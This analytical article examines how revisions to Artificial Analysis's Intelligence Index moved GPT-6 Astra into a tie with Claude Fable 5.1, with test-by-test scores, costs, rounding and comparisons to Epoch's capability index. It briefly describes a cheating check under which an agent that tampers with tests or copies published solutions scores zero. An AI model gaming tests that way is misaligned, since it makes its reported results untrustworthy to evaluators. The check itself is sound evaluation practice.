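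Zapier tests models on the same private tasks, which provides an outside check on these results that AA-Briefcase lacks. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that Fable 5.1 fully completed 31.4% of the tasks, with Claude Opus 5 stepping in on about 40% of them. Artificial Analysis measured a completion rate of 32.1%.

As with AA-Briefcase, developers can still practice on similar tasks. Zapier has published 600 of them and explains how to use the benchmark to train models.

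### Partial credit and the guardrail rule

Zapier gives a model credit only for tasks that it completes in full. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit, and added "AA" to the name to mark the difference. It sorts the checks for each task into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. If a task has m objectives and the agent achieves c of them, its score for the task is

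s = c / m if it breaks no guardrail, and s = 0 if it breaks any.

The test's Score, which counts toward the Index, is the average of s over all 657 tasks. A separate figure, Tasks Completed, is the share of tasks with s = 1.

One of Zapier's public examples shows how far apart the two can be. A sales agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right teams. The deal is worth €120,000, or $156,000 at the latest exchange rate in a spreadsheet. According to an email, the executive team must be told about wins from the largest class of customer, and the support escalation team must also be told about any serious open complaint. There is one, but it is filed under Meridian's parent account.

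The task has three objectives: update the deal, email the executives and email the escalation team, with the correct details in both messages. It also has three guardrails, each of which forbids sending the notice to a particular wrong team. Four possible attempts would be marked as follows:

| What the agent does | Objectives achieved | Guardrail broken | Score | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
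| Gets everything right | 3 of 3 | No | 100% | Yes |
| Misses the complaint and doesn't email the escalation team | 2 of 3 | No | 67% | No |
| Uses an old exchange rate, so both emails give $132,000 | 1 of 3 | No | 33% | No |
| Gets everything right but also emails the general sales team | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0% | No |

Across these four attempts, the Score would be 50% and Tasks Completed 25%.

The guardrail rule discourages an agent from emailing everybody in the hope of reaching the right person. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrail, but it scores zero because it achieves no objectives. The rule can lower scores substantially. In July, Fable 5 achieved 73% of the objectives but scored only 48.6%. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* reported that Gemini 4 Carbon achieved 94% of the objectives and scored 77.8%.

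Shepard and Salimans reject partial credit because businesses do not want half-finished workflows. But partial credit separates models better when they complete few tasks, as in April, when the best model completed 9.9%. That advantage had shrunk by September, when Astra completed 41.6% of tasks and had a Score of 68.5%.

Partial credit also seems inconsistent with GDP.pdf, where Artificial Analysis gives no points for an answer that misses even one criterion. Forgetting a major customer's complaint could easily do as much damage as missing a footnote. At a weight of 5%, though, the choice between the two measures changes Astra's Index score by only about 1.3 points.

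## GPT-6 Astra's results, test by test

Artificial Analysis used version 4.1.1 of the Index in its launch text of 3 September, then replaced that text on 9 September with one that uses version 4.3. It reached different verdicts in the two texts, although the model and its prices were the same.

Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, but its higher prices outweighed the saving, according to the opening of the launch text, which OODA Loop's news brief *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves. On those results, a developer who already used Sol had little reason to switch.

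The replacement text from Artificial Analysis (2026) opens with the tie for first place and Astra's lower cost, and it compares Astra with Sol on most of the tests. The company published its full results as charts. The table collects the figures that the company or others also gave in writing, most of which date from 4 to 9 September.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
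|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.1% | 52.0% | 49.0% | 39.9% |
| AutomationBench-AA, Score | 68.5% | – | – | 60% |
| AutomationBench-AA, Tasks Completed | 41.6% | 32.1% | 28.3% | – |
| GDP.pdf (4 September) | 33.2% | 26.2% | – | 28.2% |
| GDP.pdf (9 September) | 31% | – | – | 27% |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 51% | 72.6%* | – | 92% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 points above Sol | 67.2%* | – | – |
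| AA-Briefcase, Elo | about 90 above Sol | above Astra | above Astra | – |
| GDPval-AA v2, Elo | about 45 below Sol | 1,853* | 1,824* | – |
| SciCode | below Fable 5.1 | 62.0%* | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 59.1%* | 53%† | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (removed in version 4.3) | – | 91.4%* | 89%† | 89%† |

\* Measured for version 4.1.1. The company later re-anchored the GDPval-AA ratings and regraded SciCode.
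† Reported in July, under version 4.1.

The SciCode figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Tabbit's *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of the company's evaluation, and the July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The July and September columns don't quite match on Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder reported 53% for both Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but by 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 55.5%. In between, Artificial Analysis changed the model that grades the answers, which probably explains the difference, so the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 may be smaller than six points.

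### Where Astra gained on Sol

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 19.2 percentage points higher than Sol. With 66 tasks and three attempts at each, the scores correspond to 117 successful attempts for Astra, 103 for Fable 5.1, 97 for Opus 5 and 79 for Sol. Astra's lead of 14 attempts over Fable 5.1 could come from as few as five tasks. Its lead of 38 over Sol must come from at least 13 tasks, so it is much less likely to depend on which tasks were in the set.

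Terminal-Bench 2.1, the older edition of the test, hid differences like this. Opus 5 and Sol both scored 89% on it, but they were nine points apart on version 4.0.

Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, the test of business workflows, just ahead of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 at 66.7%. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 62.2% and also beat Sol. Astra's lead over the Claude models is clearer on the stricter measure, which counts only workflows completed in full without breaking a rule. Astra completed about 273 of the 657 workflows this way, Fable 5.1 about 211 and Opus 5 about 186.

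On AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Under the Elo formula, a gap of that size means Astra's work should beat Sol's about 63 times in 100. Artificial Analysis had reported a gain of about 85 points on 4 September, but the difference is negligible because the company estimates the rating from a sample of comparisons. Astra did better than Sol on the rubric checks and on the quality of its analysis. It still ranked behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

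The most striking change was on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge. Of every 100 questions that Sol failed to answer correctly, it answered 92 wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other eight. Astra answered 51 of every 100 wrongly. A model can lower this rate by declining more often, but its accuracy then usually falls because it loses some lucky guesses. Astra's accuracy instead rose by four points.

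Fable 5.1 guesses more than Astra but also knows more, which makes the two harder to compare. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong by guessing is

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Fable 5.1 answers about 24% of all questions wrongly (0.328 × 0.726). Astra, with a hallucination rate of 51%, gives fewer wrong answers only if its accuracy is above about 53%, so the hallucination rate alone isn't enough to tell which model misleads its users less often.

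### Where Astra lost ground

Astra's rating on GDPval-AA v2, the older office-work test, was about 45 points below Sol's. By the Elo formula, judges would prefer Astra's files to Sol's in about 44 of 100 comparisons. Astra was further behind the best model, Opus 5. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put Opus 5 more than 100 points ahead of Sol. If that gap still held in September, judges would prefer Astra's files to Opus 5's in only about 30 of 100 comparisons.

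Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra also stopped working much earlier. The test allows up to 250 turns, and in each turn the model takes an action and sees the result. Astra used 24 turns per task at max effort, Sol used 45, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 used 60 each. The models' order by turns roughly matches their order by rating, which suggests that Astra finished too soon, although four models are too few to establish that. A turn can contain a single command or a long script, so Astra's low count may partly reflect doing more in each turn.

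The AA-Briefcase results suggest that Astra's lower turn count may have hurt its presentation. Astra's analysis improved on that test, but its presentation rating fell below Sol's, which remained the highest of any model. In June, the models with the best presentation on AA-Briefcase repeatedly opened images of their finished pages to check them, which takes extra turns. GDPval-AA has no rubric that rewards a correct but plain document, so a model that skips the final polishing could lose there while gaining on AA-Briefcase. This explanation fits the results, but Artificial Analysis reported the turn counts without saying that they caused the lower rating.

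Artificial Analysis reported that Astra was also weaker than Fable 5.1 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, so Astra's lead on command-line work does not extend to every kind of coding.

### Two sets of GDP.pdf figures

Astra led GDP.pdf, the test of reading professional documents, in both September accounts. It scored 33.2% to Sol's 28.2% in the announcement of version 4.2, but 31% to 27% in the article as rewritten five days later. Rounding can't explain these differences. Each model makes 500 attempts, so Astra's 33.2% is 166 perfect answers. A score that rounds to 31% is at most 157, at least nine fewer.

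Artificial Analysis's version history lists one change that could explain why both scores fell. Version 4.3 shrinks page images more widely, which makes footnotes and table entries harder to read. But the company has not linked the new figures to this change, and chance differences between two runs could also move a score by about two points. The 33.2% score is from version 4.2 and the 31% score is from version 4.3. Astra led Sol by four or five points in both versions.

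### Cost and token use

Running Astra at max effort on version 4.3 cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Both models have list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the gap comes from how many tokens each one used. Astra produced 27,000 output tokens per task, costing about $1.35, while Fable 5.1 produced 78,000, costing about $3.90. Output therefore explains about $2.55 of the $4.37 gap, and the remaining $1.82 must be mostly input. This split is rough, partly because other Claude models with their own prices handled some of Fable 5.1's requests.

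Input matters so much because an agent usually reads the record of its earlier work again at every turn. If each turn adds t tokens to the record, then over n turns the model reads

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. With the turn counts from GDPval-AA, this gives 300t for Astra, 1,035t for Sol and 1,830t for Fable 5.1. Halving the number of turns thus cuts the reading by much more than half. The effect on the bill is smaller, since developers charge far less for cached input, which is text that their system has recently processed and stored.

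The comparison with Sol looks odd at first. Astra's prices are 2.5 times as high, yet it cost only about 60% more per task:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Input written to the cache | $5.00 | $12.50 |
| Output | $20.00 | $50.00 |

Every price rose by the same factor, so the calculation is simple. Let u be Astra's token use as a fraction of Sol's, with each kind of token counted at its price. Then

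cost ratio = 2.5 × u

and a ratio of 1.6 means that u = 0.64. Astra used about 36% fewer tokens by value, which canceled a large part of the price increase. It also follows that Sol cost about $2.04 per task.

At launch, the two models had the same Index score, so Astra's extra cost brought no advantage on the Index. On version 4.3, Astra scored six points higher. Whether that is worth the extra cost depends on the work, but the higher score improved Astra's standing on cost more than any change in its price did.

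These dollar figures are estimates of typical spending. Artificial Analysis combines the token counts that each developer reports with its own measurements of how often a model's input comes from the cache. Cost per task also depends on the tasks. On version 5 of the Index, the same model at the same prices cost $6.24. Dollars are a safer measure than token counts, which are only roughly comparable between companies because each divides text into tokens in its own way.

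Astra used few tokens but was still slow. On version 5, Artificial Analysis estimated that it took 19.2 minutes per task at max effort, compared with a median of 13.1 minutes for similar models.

### Does testing Astra at five effort levels flatter it?

A model is on the cost frontier if no rival scores at least as high for less money. All five of Astra's effort levels were on it in version 4.3, from low at $0.82 per task to max at $3.26. Artificial Analysis emphasized this result and a similar one for output tokens.

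The number of points a model has on the frontier is a poor measure of success, because a developer can increase it by offering more settings. Astra's five settings give it five chances to appear. If OpenAI offered only the max setting, Astra would have a single point on the chart, and no one would describe it as occupying much of the frontier.

But an extra setting doesn't get onto the frontier automatically. A setting that costs more than a rival with an equal or better score stays off it, however many others the model has. The settings are also real options for a customer, and they can be very different products. The results for version 5 show how different:

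| Astra's effort level | Index score (version 5) | Output tokens for the whole Index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Moving Astra from the high setting to max added two points to its score and more than doubled its output. At its default setting, Astra scored five points lower than at max, the setting behind its headline score, and used about a third as many tokens.

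Artificial Analysis also tests the rivals at several settings. In its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, which uses the slightly later version 4.3.2, the low setting cost $2.37 per task for Fable 5.1 and $1.10 for Opus 5. Either model could also have occupied the cheaper part of the frontier, but both cost more there than Astra. The comparison of $3.26 with $7.63 doesn't depend on the lower settings.

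Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5.1 on the frontier at both xhigh and max, each with a score of 53. Astra had the same rounded score for less than half the cost of Fable 5.1 at max, a difference of $4.37 per task. A model stays on the frontier only if it scores higher than every cheaper model, so Fable 5.1 seems to have been ahead of Astra by a fraction of a point before rounding.

### The Coding Agent Index

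Astra did better at launch on the company's separate Coding Agent Index, which tests Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Astra scored 67, three points behind Fable 5.1. According to the launch text that Willison quoted, Astra was two points ahead of Sol at about the same cost.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records an update from version 1.4 to version 1.5 in September. The company had announced on 7 September that it would soon bring Terminal-Bench 4.0 into this index too, and the article of 9 September already has the new scores:

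| Model | 3 September (version 1.4) | 9 September (version 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 67 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65* | 55 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | about 67 | 54 |

\* Calculated from Astra's reported two-point lead.

The score is the plain average of three tests: Terminal-Bench; DeepSWE, which has 113 long programming tasks in existing projects; and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which has 124 questions that require an agent to trace how a program works. On version 1.5, Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench, 62% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 68% on DeepSWE, for an average of 62%. Its predecessor, Sol, scored 37%, 54% and 72%, respectively. Astra's advantage came mostly from Terminal-Bench, and it scored four points lower than Sol on DeepSWE.

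Fable 5.1 lost eight points in the update and Astra lost five, which closed the gap. Artificial Analysis changed all three tests, so it's impossible to tell from the totals how much each change contributed. Terminal-Bench became harder. DeepSWE kept its tasks but got new environments and a separate system for checking the code. SWE-Atlas-QnA got a new grading method with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

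Astra's 56% and Sol's 37% on Terminal-Bench are also each about three points lower than their results on the Intelligence Index. The reason may be the different harness, or the check for cheating described in *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, the German edition of Artificial Analysis' methodology. A model reads the full record of every successful attempt, and an agent that tampered with the tests or copied a published solution gets zero.

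At max effort, Astra cost $7.09 per coding task, about 15% more than Sol, 30% less than Opus 5 and 40% less than Fable 5.1. It used a third as many tokens as Sol at 2.5 times the price, which should have made it about 17% cheaper than Sol, so the tokens it saved must have been cheaper than average. They were probably mostly cached input, which makes up much of what an agent reads over a long task and costs a tenth of the normal input price.

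## How the revisions moved GPT-6 Astra to a shared first place

In rounded figures, Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from five points to two, and then to zero. The unrounded lead was about 4.5 points at the start and probably between zero and one at the end. Version 4.2 helped Astra mostly by adding GDP.pdf, on which Astra led, and by halving the weight of GDPval-AA v2, an office-work test on which it did badly. Version 4.3 then replaced two tests with ones on which Astra beat Fable 5.1.

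Artificial Analysis has not published a breakdown of the change, so the one below was calculated independently from the company's weights and the scores that it or others have published in writing. Several of Astra's scores appeared only in charts, so parts of the breakdown are ranges or remainders.

### From test scores to a lead

The Index is a weighted sum of test scores, so one model's lead over another is the weighted sum of its leads on the separate tests:

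Lead = w₁(f₁ − a₁) + w₂(f₂ − a₂) + … + wₙ(fₙ − aₙ)

Here f is Fable 5.1's score on a test, a is Astra's, and w is the test's weight. If both models get the same score on a test, it adds nothing to the lead, however hard the test is.

Two of the tests produce Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts with

x = 100 × (R − 500) / 2000

where R is the rating. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 100 count as 100, so the formula treats all ratings under 500 alike, and all ratings over 2,500. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a rating of 1,694 on AA-Briefcase, which converts to 59.7. At the weight of 15% that the test received three days later, this comes to 9.0 Index points. A lead of 100 rating points is always worth 5 points on the test.

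Outsiders can't reproduce the totals exactly. The Index uses a frozen AA-Briefcase rating, while the rating on the model's page can change later. Raschka (2026), who records Index scores in an online gallery of model architectures, gives this mismatch and rounding as reasons his category scores may not average to the official total. The difference is tiny for Mistral Large 4, whose four categories average 26.05 compared with an official score of 26.0.

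### Where Fable 5.1's first lead came from

The company displayed scores of 66 and 61 on version 4.1.1. LLMBase's *GPT-6 Astra (max) vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, a page on a model comparison site, lists them as 65.7 and 61.2, a lead of 4.5 points.

GDPval-AA v2 accounted for a large part of Fable 5.1's lead over Astra. Fable 5.1 was rated 29 points above Claude Opus 5, which had been more than 100 points above GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Astra was about 45 points below Sol in September. Together, these gaps put Fable 5.1 about 174 rating points ahead of Astra, or 8.7 points on the 100-point scale. That was worth 1.7 Index points at the test's old weight of 20%. The estimate is rough because it combines comparisons from different dates, and it is probably a little low because it counts Opus 5's lead over Sol as exactly 100 points.

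The two coding tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode, supplied another 1.1 points. LLMBase lists a "coding index" of 81.6 for Fable 5.1 and 76.9 for Astra. Fable 5.1's figure is what you get by counting its Terminal-Bench score twice and its SciCode score once:

(2 × 91.4 + 62.0) / 3 = 81.6

This matches the weights of 16% and 8% in version 4.1.1. The coding tests therefore contributed 24% of the 4.7-point difference.

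Astra recovered some points on other tests. Its lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience (51% against 72.6% for Fable 5.1) was worth 0.9 points, even at a weight of 4%. It also scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, the science test that version 4.2 dropped. OpenAI's own table, which eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* quotes, has Astra at 96.0% and Fable 5.1 at 93.7%, a difference worth 0.1 points.

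These four items leave Fable 5.1 ahead by 1.9 points. The other 2.6 points must have come from the five remaining parts of the Index: the banking test, Humanity's Last Exam, factual accuracy, long documents and physics.

### Version 4.2: from 4.5 points to about 2

Artificial Analysis announced only the order of the two models on version 4.2, so the lead of two points depends on the scores of 57 and 55 in the press. Because both are rounded, the real lead could have been anything from just over one point to just under three. Taking it as two gives this breakdown, in Index points, with positive numbers favoring Fable 5.1:

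| Part of the Index | Weight, 4.1.1 → 4.2 | Lead in 4.1.1 | Lead in 4.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% → 10% | +1.7 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| GDP.pdf | 0 → 10% | – | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% → 5% | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% → 0 | −0.1 | – | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode | 24% → 20% | +1.1 | +0.7 to +1.4 | −0.4 to +0.3 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 46% → 55% | +2.6 | +1.5 to +2.2 | −1.1 to −0.4 |
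| **Total** | | **+4.5** | **about +2** | **about −2.5** |

Of the new tests, GDP.pdf had the clearest effect. Astra scored 33.2% on it and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. At a weight of 10%, this 7.0-point difference moved the Index by 0.7 points in Astra's favor. The full effect of adding the test was larger because its weight came from the old tests, which Fable 5.1 led by 4.5 points on average. Taking 10% of the weight from a cross-section of those tests cut Fable 5.1's lead by another 0.45 points, for a total of about 1.15.

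AA-Briefcase, the other new test, favored Fable 5.1, though it's hard to say by how much. Before the company re-anchored the ratings, Opus 5 was nine points behind Fable 5.1 and Astra ranked behind Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 led Astra by at least nine points. A nine-point lead is worth less than 0.1 Index points, and it would have taken a lead of 93 to cancel out the effect of GDP.pdf. Because there is no written rating for Astra, AA-Briefcase stays in the last row of the table.

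Halving the weight of GDPval-AA v2, an office-work test on which Astra did poorly, also helped Astra, though less than GDP.pdf did. The cut took 0.9 points off Fable 5.1's lead, but Fable 5.1 also led on the other old tests by about 3.5 percentage points on average. If the freed weight had gone to those tests, the lead would have shrunk by only about 0.5 points.

Removing GPQA Diamond cost Astra its 0.1-point edge on that test.

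The range for the coding tests comes from Astra's two missing scores. Its coding index of 76.9 gives their weighted average but not the individual scores. Astra scored below Fable 5.1 on SciCode, so its score there was at most 62.0%, and its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score was therefore at least 84.4%. If it also did no better than Fable 5.1's 91.4% on Terminal-Bench, its SciCode score was at least 47.9%. Version 4.2 gave the two tests equal weight, which helped Fable 5.1 if most of its lead over Astra was on SciCode and helped Astra if most of that lead was on Terminal-Bench.

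That leaves between 0.4 and 1.1 points in the last row, though rounding in the reported scores could move this by a full point either way. The banking test is a likely source, since its weight fell from 14% to 5%. If Fable 5.1 had led that test by 10 percentage points, the cut would have reduced its Index lead by 0.9 points.

The last row also includes the effects of regrading, which seem to have been small. Regrading changes the lead only if it helps one model more than the other. If the corrected answer keys of AA-LCR had given Astra four more right answers than Fable 5.1, out of 100 questions, the lead would have shrunk by 0.2 points.

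Fable 5.1's total can be used to check this. Under version 4.2's weights, its scores from before the regrading add up to 50.0 points, excluding AA-LCR and the physics test CritPt. Its total on version 4.1.1 implies that its scores on those two tests summed to about 114. Any CritPt score between 16% and 36% would then give a total that rounds to 57, the figure reported in the press. The new weights and tests can therefore account for Fable 5.1's drop from 66 to 57 even if the regrading had no effect. No similar check is possible for Astra.

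### Version 4.3: from about 2 points to less than 1

Only 15% of the weight changed hands in version 4.3, so the results on those tests had to change a lot. To close a gap of two points, Astra needed to gain an average of

2 / 0.15 = 13.3 percentage points

on Fable 5.1 when the new tests replaced the old ones. This is a relative gain. It could come from Astra doing well on the new tests or from Fable 5.1 losing an advantage it had on the old ones.

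Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounted for part of the change. Astra led Fable 5.1 on it by 7.1 percentage points, worth 0.71 Index points at the test's 10% weight. Based on the range above, Astra had been anywhere from level with Fable 5.1 to seven percentage points behind on version 2.1. Replacing that version therefore moved the lead by 0.7 to 1.4 Index points in Astra's favor. If the total change was two points, the other 0.6 to 1.3 came from replacing τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA. That would require Astra to gain 12 to 26 percentage points on Fable 5.1, because the weight is only 5%.

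Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA and confirmed that this was higher than Fable 5.1's score, which it did not state. The Index totals allow a rough estimate. Fable 5.1 fell from 91.4% on the old Terminal-Bench to 52.0% on the new one, which took 3.9 points off its Index total. The total fell by four points overall, from 57 to 53, so replacing the banking test with AutomationBench-AA must have made little difference. Fable 5.1's score on AutomationBench-AA was therefore probably not far from its 47% on the banking test.

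Rounding makes that estimate uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, but the estimate looks reasonable because the older Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% in July. A score of 47% would put Astra about 21 percentage points ahead, equivalent to 1.1 points on the Index.

Astra's Terminal-Bench score also fell, to 59.1%. That drop alone would have lowered its Index score by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but the total fell by only about two, mostly because Astra did well on business workflows.

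Rounding makes the size of the change uncertain. The lead could have been as small as one point on version 4.2 and as large as one point on version 4.3, so the actual change was anywhere from almost nothing to three points, and the average swing on the replaced tests was anywhere from almost nothing to 20 percentage points. A smaller complication is that Astra's later score on GDP.pdf was about two percentage points lower than its first. That would have lowered its Index score by 0.2 points, but Fable 5.1's score on the test may have fallen too.

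### How other weightings would rank the two models

When two models are tied, any change in the weights can break the tie. Suppose a test's weight changes from w to w′, and the other weights shrink or grow in proportion to make room. If one model leads on that test by d percentage points, its new lead on the Index is

d × (w′ − w) / (1 − w)

Giving more weight to a test thus always favors the model that leads on it. The results for four alternatives, starting from an exact tie on version 4.3, are:

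| Change in weight | Leader on the test | Leader on the Index |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 from 10% to 20%, as in version 4.1.1 | Fable 5.1, by about 8.7 | Fable 5.1, by 1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 10% to 16%, the old edition's weight in version 4.1.1 | Astra, by 7.1 | Astra, by 0.5 |
| GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%, as in version 5 | Astra, by 7.0 | Fable 5.1, by 0.4 |
| Non-hallucination from 5% to 0 | Astra, by 21.6 | Fable 5.1, by 1.1 |

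None of these weightings is unreasonable, and the company itself has used the first three, but the order of the models depends on which one you pick. If Fable 5.1 was a fraction of a point ahead, as its place on the cost frontier suggests, its leads in the table would be a little larger and Astra's lead in the second row could disappear.

Astra's tendency to decline questions it can't answer (last row) was worth 1.1 Index points, more than its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A reader who cares only about how many questions a model gets right would drop that component and rank Fable 5.1 first.

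If Artificial Analysis had kept the weights of version 4.1.1 and only swapped in the two new tests of version 4.3, Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have had a weight of 16% and AutomationBench-AA 14%. On the estimates above, this would have cut Fable 5.1's lead by 3.9 to 4.8 points, leaving the models about level without AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf or any reweighting. But the calculation magnifies the rounding error. If the second revision narrowed the gap by 1.5 points instead of two, Fable 5.1 would still have led by one to two points. The calculation does suggest that the choice of tests mattered at least as much as the weights.

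Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into separate indices for particular professions. Its Finance & Accounting Index, for example, takes 30% of its score from AA-Omniscience questions on business subjects and another 30% from GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives these scores at max effort, from the time of version 4.3.2:

| Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
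|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 |
| Finance & Accounting | 56 | 55 |
| Strategy & Ops | 60 | 57 |
| Legal | 60 | 59 |
| Healthcare & Medical | 58 | 52 |

Fable 5.1 led all four indexes. This fits the other evidence, since all four include the office-work tests and none includes Terminal-Bench, where Astra was ahead. Each is meant for one kind of work, so none is a neutral alternative to the Intelligence Index. An engineering index that includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 might have favored Astra, but the comparison gives no written score for it. Although the two models tie on the main Index, the company's own figures show a difference relevant to a law firm or a hospital.

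### What a displayed tie means

The company rounds its scores, so two models shown as tied may still differ by less than one point. Rounding can also exaggerate a gap, as it did with the lead on launch day.

Even an unrounded score would vary if the company ran the tests again. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the Index, based on more than ten repeats of all its tests on certain models. If that means up to one Index point either way, and the errors of two models are independent, the interval for the difference between them is up to

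√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points

By this standard, the 4.5-point lead on version 4.1.1 was clearly real. The lead of about two points on version 4.2 was probably real too, unless the lead before rounding was only one point. On version 4.3, the difference was too small to tell the models apart.

One critic fairly complained that the company had not published the data behind the interval or explained how it calculated it. The repeats covered only "certain models", and without the results nobody outside the company can check whether those models vary as much from run to run as Astra and Fable 5.1 do. Version 4.3 also added two tests that the estimate for version 4.2 could not have covered. Artificial Analysis is more open about some of the component tests, and its GDPval-AA leaderboard gives a confidence interval for each model's rating.

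The scores at lower effort levels also suggest that a difference of one point means little. On version 4.3.2, the two models compared as follows:

| Effort level | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 53 | 53 |
| Xhigh | 53 | 52 |
| High | 51 | 51 |
| Medium | 49 | 50 |
| Low | 47 | 46 |

The lead changes twice and never exceeds one point. Each developer names its own levels, so "medium" may not mean the same amount of computation for both models. On the Legal Index, Fable 5.1 even scored one point higher at xhigh than at max.

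Repeating the same tests also can't reveal how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, such as the 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0. If a model solves 55% of them, and always either solves or fails a given task, the standard error from the choice of tasks is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 66) ≈ 6.1 percentage points

or 0.6 Index points at a weight of 10%. The corresponding 95% interval is ±1.2 points, wider than the one the company claims for the whole Index. The uncertainty in a comparison is smaller, because both models face the same tasks and tend to find the same ones hard. But Astra's edge of 0.71 points on this test could easily have been half as large, or twice as large, with a different set of equally good tasks.

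## How other evaluations ranked GPT-6 Astra

Evidence from outside Artificial Analysis fits the revised ranking better than the first ranking, which placed GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost every other published result shows Astra ahead of Sol, often by a wide margin. It is less certain whether Astra also caught up with Claude Fable 5.1, because results vary by subject and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI.

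### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The closest counterpart to the Intelligence Index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, instead of setting a weight for each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced this approach. The AI models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, because overlapping results tie the benchmarks to a common scale.

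Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. The original version of the method uses the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

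The curve is steepest at 50% and almost flat near the top, so a saturated test has little influence on the estimate. Scoring one percentage point above the prediction on a test raises a model's estimated capability about 6.5 times as much if the prediction was 50% as it does if the prediction was 96%, given equal slopes. A test like GPQA Diamond therefore loses influence on the ECI automatically, whereas Artificial Analysis had to remove it from its index.

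Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's launch, Claude Fable 5 stood at 162.5, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and Sol at 161.1.

According to unconfirmed figures from after the launch, Astra scored 166, Fable 5.1 scored 164 and Sol scored 162. If these figures are right, Astra's lead was equal to about 15 weeks of progress at the recent rate over Sol and about seven weeks over Fable 5.1. Astra and Sol came out eight weeks apart. A score of 166 would be close to the 165.3 that Epoch's trend line predicted for a new leading model on 3 September, so Astra would be a normal step forward on this measure.

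A two-point lead on the ECI is small, since Epoch's 90% intervals for Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were each about six points wide. In November, Epoch switched the index to a Bayesian model, partly to compare AI models directly, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The ECI also omits some of the work on which Fable 5.1 was stronger. It accepts only scores between 0 and 1, which rules out Elo-rated tests such as Artificial Analysis's two office-work tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the ECI takes each model's best score on a benchmark across all settings. Some of those scores come from the developers, and Epoch adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards to limit cherry-picking.

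Epoch also calculates separate scores for math and software engineering. For each subject, it keeps its estimates of the benchmarks' difficulty and slope and re-estimates a model's capability using only the results in that subject. In the unconfirmed figures, Astra is ahead of Fable in math, with a score of 170, but behind it in software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167. The software engineering scores therefore reverse the two models' order in the overall ranking.

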